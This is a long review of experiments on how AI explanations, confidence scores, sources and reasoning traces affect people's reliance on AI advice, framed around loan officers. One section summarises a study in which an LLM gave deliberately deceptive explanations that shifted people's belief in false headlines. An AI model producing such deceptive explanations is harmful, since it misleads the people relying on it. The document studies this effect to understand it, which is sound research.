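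The two losses call for different remedies. If officers follow the model too seldom, the bank could simply tell them how accurate it is, but if they follow it in the wrong cases, they need information that distinguishes its likely errors from its likely successes. Guo and colleagues found mainly discrimination loss when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. Participants relied on the AI too much, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. An overall improvement doesn't show that people have become better at choosing when to follow the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, without evidence that participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

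The figure of 90 is optimistic because it assumes that the officers could have identified every case where the model was wrong and they were right. If nothing in the files distinguishes those ten cases from the other 30 disagreements, the best policy is to always follow the model, which gives 80. Guo and colleagues use a similarly generous upper limit in their main analyses, but they reached the same conclusions with a stricter estimate that groups similar cases together.

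RAIR and RSR also score each decision by its outcome. Suppose a loan officer follows a model that is right about 95% of similar applicants but wrong about this one. If her own first decision was right, following the model lowers her RSR, even though it was the sensible choice. Guo and colleagues' framework scores people by what they could have expected at the time. It can also weight some errors more heavily than others, which matters to a bank that loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer.

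Asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice may change how they behave. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest and found that reliance was closer to the ideal when people made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. Twenty of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this procedure, so participants in those studies may have relied on AI more appropriately than officers who see the model's advice as soon as they open a file.

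Most of these experiments also measured reliance only once. Raees and Papangelis found few studies of how reliance changes as people gain experience with a system, and few of reliance on generative AI, whose answers often can't be marked simply as right or wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar point about personal and moral advice. If someone asks a chatbot whether to borrow money to help her brother, there may be no correct answer, and without one researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR.

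## What explanations do to trust and reliance in experiments

In early experiments, participants who saw an AI's advice and its reasons often made better decisions than people working alone. This seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight such studies, including Zhang and colleagues' income task and the experiments on New York flats. In all eight, participants would have done better by copying every answer the AI gave. In the study that asked people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, for example, they were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

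### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help when copying the AI has no advantage. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, kept about 100 for each version of each task. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of these reviews. In pilot tests, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. Other participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI scored 65% on these questions, and people scored 67%.

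One group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. No software at the time could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers used short arguments for the AI's answer. These were based on a preparation book when the AI was right and written by hand when it was wrong.

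On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. When highlighted words were added as an explanation, they scored 88%. The AI's help also raised accuracy on the other two tasks, and explanations again made no significant difference.

These averages combine two opposite effects that nearly cancelled out. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, so people became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With a much more accurate AI, the same behaviour would have raised the average and looked like better judgment, as in the example of the hundred loan decisions.

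Better explanations did not solve the problem. In one version, a researcher picked the most convincing phrases in each review by hand. For beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these phrases rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. Another version also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

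The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. People could easily spot most of these mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who noticed a few of them learned to rely on the AI less. In the survey afterwards, people who had judged book reviews were the most likely to say they ignored the AI.

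### Pooled results on decisions

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need a group that sees the AI's prediction without one. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment with such a group, using two real datasets. The AI's predictions generally made people more accurate, and adding explanations had no significant further effect. Without the prediction-only group, the researchers could easily have attributed the improvement to the explanations.

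Two meta-analyses pool experiments of this kind. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined results from nine articles on classification tasks. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the exercise with 27. Both express an effect as the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. The table gives the pooled effects with their 95% confidence intervals:

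| Meta-analysis | AI with explanations, compared with no AI | AI with explanations, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

People clearly do better with explained advice than with no advice, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the advice itself. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is less than one percentage point. Haag's estimate is based on 7,706 participants and is statistically significant, while Schemmer and colleagues had only 999 observations for this comparison.

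Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which rises if, for example, researchers don't report how they assigned people to groups or if they exclude many participants afterwards. In the low-risk studies, explanations added only 0.05, which could be due to chance. In the high-risk studies, they added 0.28. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07 and its confidence interval just includes zero.

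Haag also compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, and found no significant difference between them. A bank would therefore have little reason to expect its officers to make better decisions if it replaced Shapley values with counterfactuals, although refused applicants might still prefer counterfactuals.

Both meta-analyses measure only whether the final decision was right, so they cannot show why an average effect is near zero. Participants may have ignored the explanations, or the explanations may have helped them when the advice was right and harmed them when it was wrong, as Bansal and colleagues found.

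### Pooled results on trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them. The estimate was 0.204 when they assumed that every study measures the same true correlation, and 0.196 when they allowed the true correlation to vary between studies. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

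In one study described by Atf and Lewis, residents of a Vienna district helped develop a digital platform that showed them their carbon footprints. They appreciated the detailed explanations of its data and calculations, but they trusted it largely because they believed that researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company.

A positive correlation between explainability and trust doesn't show that the trust is appropriate, because it doesn't take the systems' quality into account. Suppose a bank has two lending models, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and its officers rate their trust in each at 4 out of 7. The bank adds explanations to both, and both ratings rise to 5. Explainability and trust now correlate perfectly in the bank's data, but the officers trust the poor model more than before, and still just as much as the good one.

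The correlation also doesn't establish that explanations cause trust. People who are inclined to trust machines may also find explanations more convincing. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who were generally more inclined to trust automation reported understanding the AI better on every scale, whichever explanations they saw. In addition, 60 of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and Sun's results suggest that such ratings predict behaviour only moderately well.

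### Making the explanation more persuasive

Most of the pooled experiments tested highlights, charts and rules. LLMs can instead write fluent prose, which might help people more or might simply persuade them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online, who made 20 decisions each. Half predicted whether someone earned more than a set income, and half predicted whether a pupil would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the AI predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time.

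One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw an explanation, which used neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language and appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. After every decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected accuracy to fall as explanations became more persuasive. The type of explanation did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). Only neutral explanations clearly increased reliance. Mildly persuasive ones had a similar effect that was not statistically significant, and reliance tapered off with extreme ones, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing.

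Marusich and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately to find out why accuracy had not risen even though people followed a mostly correct AI more often. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI more often when it was right, so they could spot some of its mistakes. People who also saw explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, but it fits the pattern in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

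Among participants who saw only the AI's predictions, 30% beat the AI, compared with 31% of those given neutral explanations and 23% to 24% of those given persuasive ones. These differences could be due to chance. The extreme explanations also slowed people down, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared. A bank that used them might lose time without gaining accuracy.

### A chatbot that answers questions about loans

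A fixed explanation may fail because it doesn't answer the question a person has. He and colleagues used their loan experiment to test whether a choice of explanations would help. Each participant judged ten applications, and the AI was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. Another had a dashboard with five types of explanation, including Shapley values, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out different figures. Other groups had the same explanations in a chat, either scripted or run by GPT-4, which let them type any question.

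| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | LLM chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Right advice accepted after a wrong first decision (RAIR) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Right first decision kept despite wrong advice (RSR) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Average time taken | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |

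All the explanations made people agree with the AI more often, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. No group reached the 70% accuracy its members would have had by always following the AI. When the AI disagreed with a correct first decision, people who saw only the prediction kept their decision 57% of the time, compared with 11% for people who used the LLM chat. A second scripted chat, which asked people to reconsider the features behind their first decision, gave results similar to those of the first.

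With the LLM chat, RAIR rose by 0.13 and RSR fell by 0.46. If the chat had only raised the general level of reliance, the two changes would have been about the same size. The difference suggests that people also became worse at choosing when to follow the AI. The individual scores are rough, because each participant saw only three wrong predictions. The researchers also added the LLM chat as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan.

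People gained little understanding from the extra 40 minutes. When asked which three features mattered most to their decision, participants in the LLM group matched the model's ranking significantly less well than those with the dashboard or scripted chats. People with the dashboard and scripted chats rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its predictions. Their general trust and their ratings of the AI's competence did not rise significantly, so a trust questionnaire could have missed most of the change in their behaviour.

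He and colleagues suspect that exploring the AI gave people an illusion of explanatory depth. In their data, people who reported more understanding and trust, and who found the explanations more useful, also over-relied on the AI more. These results don't prove that the illusion caused the over-reliance, but they give banks reason to be wary of judging an explanation tool by how much their officers like it.

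### Explanations for deliberately false answers

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond when an AI argues for a deliberately wrong answer, whereas the AI's mistakes in the earlier experiments were genuine. The 589 participants rated how true a series of statements seemed, from 1 to 5, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their ratings.

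A false verdict without an explanation raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The verdict therefore caused most of the damage, but the explanation made it considerably worse.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. Another possibility is that honest explanations more often matched what people already believed, so people had less to change.

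When they saw deceptive explanations, people who thought they knew a topic well believed false headlines slightly more than other people did. Scoring higher on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers did not significantly protect participants. People's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation's reasons did not support its verdict than when the reasons did support it. This flaw in logic had no significant effect on belief in true headlines.

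The participants could therefore sometimes notice that a reason did not support its conclusion. But a valid argument can start from a false claim, and someone who doesn't know the facts can't tell from the argument alone that the claim is false.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Explanations sometimes change accuracy. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with university students in science and engineering, in which the results differed greatly between two kinds of task.

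The first study used visual puzzles in which the solver must work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written account from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from another model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was little changed at 48.8% with the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer, moving from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

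In the other two studies, separate groups of 20 students received different kinds of help. One study used ten hard puzzles and the other ten hard LSAT questions. The AI was right on six of the ten in each, so copying it would have scored 60%. The table shows how accurate the students were:

| Help | Visual puzzles | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | Not tested |
| AI's answer only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
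| Answer and LLM explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% | Not tested |
| Answer and expert's explanation | Not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, no addition to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy. When the AI was wrong, students with LLM explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probabilities. In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues treated this as evidence that explanations hide errors, and reported a highly significant difference in recovery from errors. But their test included a sixth "group" that was actually a rule they had applied afterwards to existing answers. In the later version, the difference is not significant (p = 0.055), and they have dropped "persuasion paradox" from the title. With only 20 students per group, a real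 difference could easily fall short of significance, so the puzzle results don't settle whether explanations make errors harder to catch.

The LSAT result is the strongest in favour of explanations in any of these experiments. LLM explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 percentage points over showing the AI's answer alone, to well above the AI's own 60%. With explanations, students accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% without them. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5%. About 16 of the 24 points came from accepting more right answers, and the other 8 from correcting more wrong ones.

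Even so, when the AI was wrong, students given LLM explanations still answered incorrectly more than half the time. The study also had no group that answered the LSAT questions without AI, so it can't show how much the AI helped. A bank whose model was wrong as often would need other safeguards besides good explanations.

Cohen and colleagues' first version also warned that people's ratings are a poor guide to performance, but their own figures don't clearly support this. On each task, students gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust to the most effective kind of help, which was probabilities for the puzzles and LLM explanations for the LSAT questions. The first study supports the warning better, because confidence rose there without any gain in accuracy.

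### Why the results differ between tasks

The form of the explanation is one likely reason for the contrast. LSAT questions and their explanations are both in words, so a student can compare a reason directly with the sentence it refers to. On a visual puzzle, she must first translate the words into shapes and positions. According to cognitive fit theory, a similar idea that Haag discusses, people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task. This could explain why no type of explanation was reliably better across all the tasks in Haag's meta-analysis, though none of these studies tested the theory directly.

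Form can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions with written explanations and found no benefit. Their comparison group was harder to improve on, since it saw the AI's confidence and already did better than either people or the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues' comparison group saw only the AI's answer and rejected more than a third of its correct answers, so even an explanation that merely encouraged agreement would have helped. The explanations also differed, since Bansal and colleagues used at most two sentences, some written by hand to defend a wrong answer, while Cohen and colleagues used an LLM's own reasoning.

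The value of an explanation also depends on what else people can see. On the puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities across several options, which could show students that its answer was uncertain. On the LSAT questions, the LLM often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and students who saw these probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer. Written reasons are more likely to help when the confidence score is misleading, because they give people something else to check.

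How easily people can recognise the AI's mistakes matters too. On the book reviews, where most of its errors were obvious to people working alone, explanations did not increase over-reliance. On the loan applications, participants had much less evidence to judge by. They could see that an applicant had a low income, but had no independent way to find out whether he would repay.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their studies changed the task, the AI model, the explanations and the probabilities together, so they can't tell which change made the difference. There may also be less variation to explain than the contrast suggests. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the effect of explanations in a new experiment could range from −0.59 to 0.74, but in Haag's larger collection a handful of unusual results accounted for most of the variation, and the rest clustered around a very small benefit.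 A bank should give more weight to the experiments that most resemble its own work. Marusich and colleagues used personal records in tables, as did He and colleagues, and in both cases explanations made people follow the AI more often without making their decisions significantly more accurate.

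## When explanations help people catch errors

A loan officer who sees a model's advice with reasons attached can accept the advice, ignore it and judge the application herself, or use the reasons to check it. The reasons can help her catch an error only if she checks. The leading account of why explanations have had mixed results is that people check advice when checking takes less effort than starting from scratch and seems more worthwhile than accepting the advice unchecked.

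### Checking an answer without solving the problem

Suppose someone asks an AI whether 8,051 is prime, and it answers that it isn't. To check this without help, she could divide 8,051 by one prime after another, and would find a factor on the twenty-third try. If the AI adds that 8,051 is 83 × 97, she can confirm the answer within a minute by multiplying the two numbers. She doesn't have to trust the AI or know how it found the factors.

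*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze in which an AI draws a route that it says leads to the exit. Finding a route can take a long time, but a person can quickly check the drawn one by following it. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general way to find a solution, but a proposed one can be checked quickly.

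Such checks can often confirm the AI's answer but not disprove it. If the drawn route passes through a wall, that route fails, but another may exist. If the AI claims that 8,051 is 81 × 99, multiplying shows that the factors are wrong, but not whether 8,051 is prime.

The same type of explanation can let people check an AI's answer on one task but not on another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, the AI can highlight "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, which confirms the answer. If they ask whether a film review is positive, the AI can highlight praise from the opening, but the review may end by calling the film terrible.

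Lists of important features seldom let a reader check the AI's answer. An AI can give a sensible reason for a wrong answer, so the reader misses the error. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a reader who notices must then solve the problem herself, which saves no time. In lending, no explanation can let a loan officer confirm that an applicant will default, because one of two applicants with identical files may default while the other repays. The officer can confirm facts in the file, such as a £14,000 debt.

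Fok and Weld classify 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where the explanations allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence had the same effect without explanations. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were published. They also put the law school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment among the tasks without verification, yet Cohen and colleagues later found a large benefit from written reasons on similar questions. Whether a reader can verify an answer seems to depend on the particular reasons given as well as the task.

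Fok and Weld also conclude that for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation accurately describes how the system reached its answer. For example, the product 83 × 97 proves that 8,051 is not prime, even if the AI reached that answer some other way. They accept that accurate explanations help developers find faults and help users learn what a system can do. An applicant who has been refused also needs an accurate explanation.

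### What checking costs and what it gains

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of each option against its likely reward, often unconsciously. Suppose a woman earns 50p for finding the right exit from a large maze, and she values each minute of effort at 5p. The AI is right 80% of the time. She needs six minutes to solve the maze herself, three to check a route described in words and half a minute to check a route drawn on the maze. If the AI's route is wrong, she solves the maze herself.

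| Option | Chance of being right | Average time | Expected reward minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 80% | None | 40p |
| Solve the maze alone | 100% | 6 minutes | 20p |
| Check the written route | 100% | 4.2 minutes | 29p |
| Check the drawn route | 100% | 1.7 minutes | 41.5p |

Checking is worth more to her than accepting the AI's answer only if the AI draws the route. If the prize were £1.20, checking the written route would also be worth more, at 99p compared with 96p for accepting. If the maze were small enough for her to solve in half a minute, neither explanation would save her anything.

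Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas on 731 people recruited online, who had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

- *Difficulty of the task.* Drawn routes made no clear difference on small or medium mazes. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, they reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. The researchers had expected a benefit on medium mazes too.
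- *Difficulty of the explanation.* People over-relied more when the AI described its route in words ("left, left, up") than when it drew the route. The written routes were no better than no explanation.
- *Visibility of the error.* When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
- *Reward.* On the largest mazes, people over-relied less when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

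In a final experiment, participants could give up part of their reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

Higher stakes don't always help people catch an AI's errors. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and offered a £1.50 bonus for accuracy. The other group heard that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, but had to be more accurate to get it. The second group took longer over cases with AI advice, accepted more wrong advice and was no more accurate. The AI gave no explanations, so participants had no easy way to check its advice. Johnson suggests that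 they found it hard to confirm their own judgments and deferred to the AI under pressure. Higher stakes may reduce over-reliance only when people can find the answer by putting in more effort.

The effort involved could be why explanations failed in earlier experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues' reviews were too easy to need an explanation, while the explanations for the law school questions were too hard to use. But unless researchers measure the effort needed to do a task and to use its explanation, almost any failure can be put down to an easy task or a difficult explanation. The mazes also favoured explanations, because a drawn route was a complete proof. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values give only a rough idea of what influenced a model and may not show whether it is right.

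### Reasons as a sign of competence

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) offer another account in *To Trust or to Think*, arguing that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. An AI that gives reasons seems more competent, so people follow it more often, regardless of what the reasons are. Their account draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking.

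The accounts lead to different expectations about the same changes:

| Change | If people weigh the cost of checking | If people take reasons as a sign of competence |
|---|---|---|
| Add reasons that are too hard to check | Over-reliance stays the same | Over-reliance rises |
| Make errors in the reasons easier to see | Over-reliance falls | Over-reliance changes little |

The written routes did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, which supports the effort-based account on the first point. But participants had already seen the AI make mistakes in a practice round, and a list of turns doesn't sound much like expertise.

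Prose from an LLM might impress people more. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional LLM. Some answers came with supporting details, which the researchers call explanations because they give reasons why the answer is correct. They made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, which fits the competence account.

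Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, as when an LLM lists three Summer Olympics in Paris and two in Tokyo but concludes that Tokyo has hosted more. People relied on wrong answers less when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. This suggests that people respond to the content of an explanation, not only to its presence. However, the contradictions arose naturally, so these three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

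Both accounts can therefore be partly right. An AI's reasons may raise people's opinion of it until they notice a flaw, and they notice more flaws when the reasons are easy to check. A cleaner test would use one task and one AI, and compare giving people no reasons, fluent reasons that nobody could check, and reasons that expose the AI's errors.

### Making people think first

If people don't examine explanations by choice, a designer can make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues call such measures cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of how much they would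 cut carbohydrates and how similar they would taste.

Two groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. Three groups had a forcing function:

- They chose a replacement themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

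A sixth group had no AI. Taken together, the forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong advice on meals where they would have chosen better alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing functions also made people follow the AI's correct advice less often.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. They found these designs harder to use, liked them less and trusted the AI less. People who scored high on Need for Cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, benefited more from these designs on average than those who scored low. A bank that introduced such a design might help its most reflective officers most, while the others might look for a way around it.

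People may abandon a correct decision even when they made it before seeing the AI's advice. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, participants with the LLM chat gave up most of their correct initial decisions when the AI disagreed.

### Evidence for and against each option

Another approach is to withhold the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) criticises systems that recommend an answer and then justify it, and proposes "evaluative AI", which shows the evidence for and against each answer the user considers. For example, a loan officer considering a refusal could see that the applicant's debts support it and the applicant's income counts against it. The officer could then check the evidence for and against approving the loan before deciding.

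Fok and Weld's maze example suggests why this could help. If people have to decide which of three exits is nearest, even a clear drawing of the route to one exit doesn't give them the answer. Fok and Weld expect that people would do better if they saw the shortest routes to all three. This is a conjecture, but it applies to any decision that depends on comparing options.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using *weight of evidence*, which measures how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis:

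$$\text{weight of evidence}=\log\frac{P(\text{fact}\mid\text{hypothesis true})}{P(\text{fact}\mid\text{hypothesis false})}$$

If a certain level of card debt is 2.25 times as common among people who default as among people who repay, its weight is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or about 0.8. A fact that is more common among people who repay gets a negative weight and is evidence against default.

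In Le and colleagues' experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this evidence than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. They also relied less on the AI, and under-relied on it slightly more than people who received a recommendation.

Weighing evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that decision makers may therefore prefer recommendations, and it recommends evaluative AI for medium- and high-stakes decisions when people have time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may remain the best choice for decisions made in large numbers. A bank could use recommendations for routine applications and give officers the evidence on both sides for the few hundred files where its model's prediction is uncertain.

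### Sources in a chatbot's answer

Sources let people check an AI's claims against something other than its own account. Kim and colleagues decided to test sources after they watched 16 people use ChatGPT and saw participants look for sources to verify its claims. In the main experiment, clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, though they increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did.

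*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so we can't assume that they found the errors by reading the sources. Kim and colleagues had also chosen accurate and relevant sources, while other researchers have found that LLM search engines often cite inaccurate ones. People who don't open the sources may find inaccurate ones just as reassuring.

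### When the evidence is one click away

Warren and colleagues made checking easier by putting the evidence on the same screen. Their 208 participants saw eight factual claims, including one that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and a certainty percentage, and participants could open each of the two documents it was based on with one click. They had up to five minutes to accept the verdict or choose to do more research.

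One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts. Fewer people opened all the evidence when they were given explanations, even though the explanations referred to it directly. People still liked the explanations and rated them as more helpful than a bare restatement of the verdict.

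This suggests that an explanation adds little once people have the evidence. It does not show that explanations do harm, because reading less evidence did not lead people to accept significantly more wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues credit the evidence with helping people judge the AI, but every group could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

Warren and colleagues removed source names from the evidence to avoid bias, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its language and statistics. A false document full of figures might have persuaded them too.

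### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

A chatbot can also prompt people to check without giving them any new evidence. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of doing this with 400 people. Participants answered two hard law school questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw ordinary advice. Others saw one of these versions:

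- A *disclaimer* at the end told them to verify the information.
- *Uncertainty highlighting* coloured the words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability.
- An *implicit answer* presented the reasoning but left participants to draw the conclusion or do the final calculation.

The table gives results for the law school questions, on which half the advice was right. Bo and colleagues' measure of self-reliance is slightly broader than Schemmer and colleagues' RSR, because it also includes people who kept a wrong answer instead of switching to a different wrong one. As before, random choices would give a total of about 1.

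| Version | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.27 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Implicit answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.21 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly improved resistance to wrong advice, but people also seemed to follow right advice less. The disclaimer produced the only significant improvement in twelve comparisons of the balance between following right and wrong advice, and nothing improved that balance on the jars. The disclaimer's effect is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every answer and couldn't show which answers were wrong. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a permanent warning.

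The other versions had clear drawbacks. On the jars, relative to the time they took to answer alone, people with implicit answers spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people with ordinary advice did. Those who saw highlighted words rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. They may also have misunderstood the colours, which showed the probability GPT-4o assigned to each word, not whether the statement was true.

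Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the law school questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had made the right choice.

### Errors planted in reasoning traces

The written steps of an LLM's reasoning seem well suited to checking, because a reader can test them one at a time. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested which of six formats makes checking easiest. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format and kept 27 that it solved correctly in all six. They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 reasoning traces. Fifty students looked for errors in a mix of sound and faulty traces, without knowing which were which.

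| Format | Chosen as most helpful overall | Noticed a problem in a faulty trace | False alarm on a sound trace | Found the right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0% | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
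| Plan, then solution | 26% | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Smaller subproblems | 22% | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

The figures for finding the right step include only faulty traces in which the student picked a specific step. The remaining 10% of students found the formats equally helpful overall.

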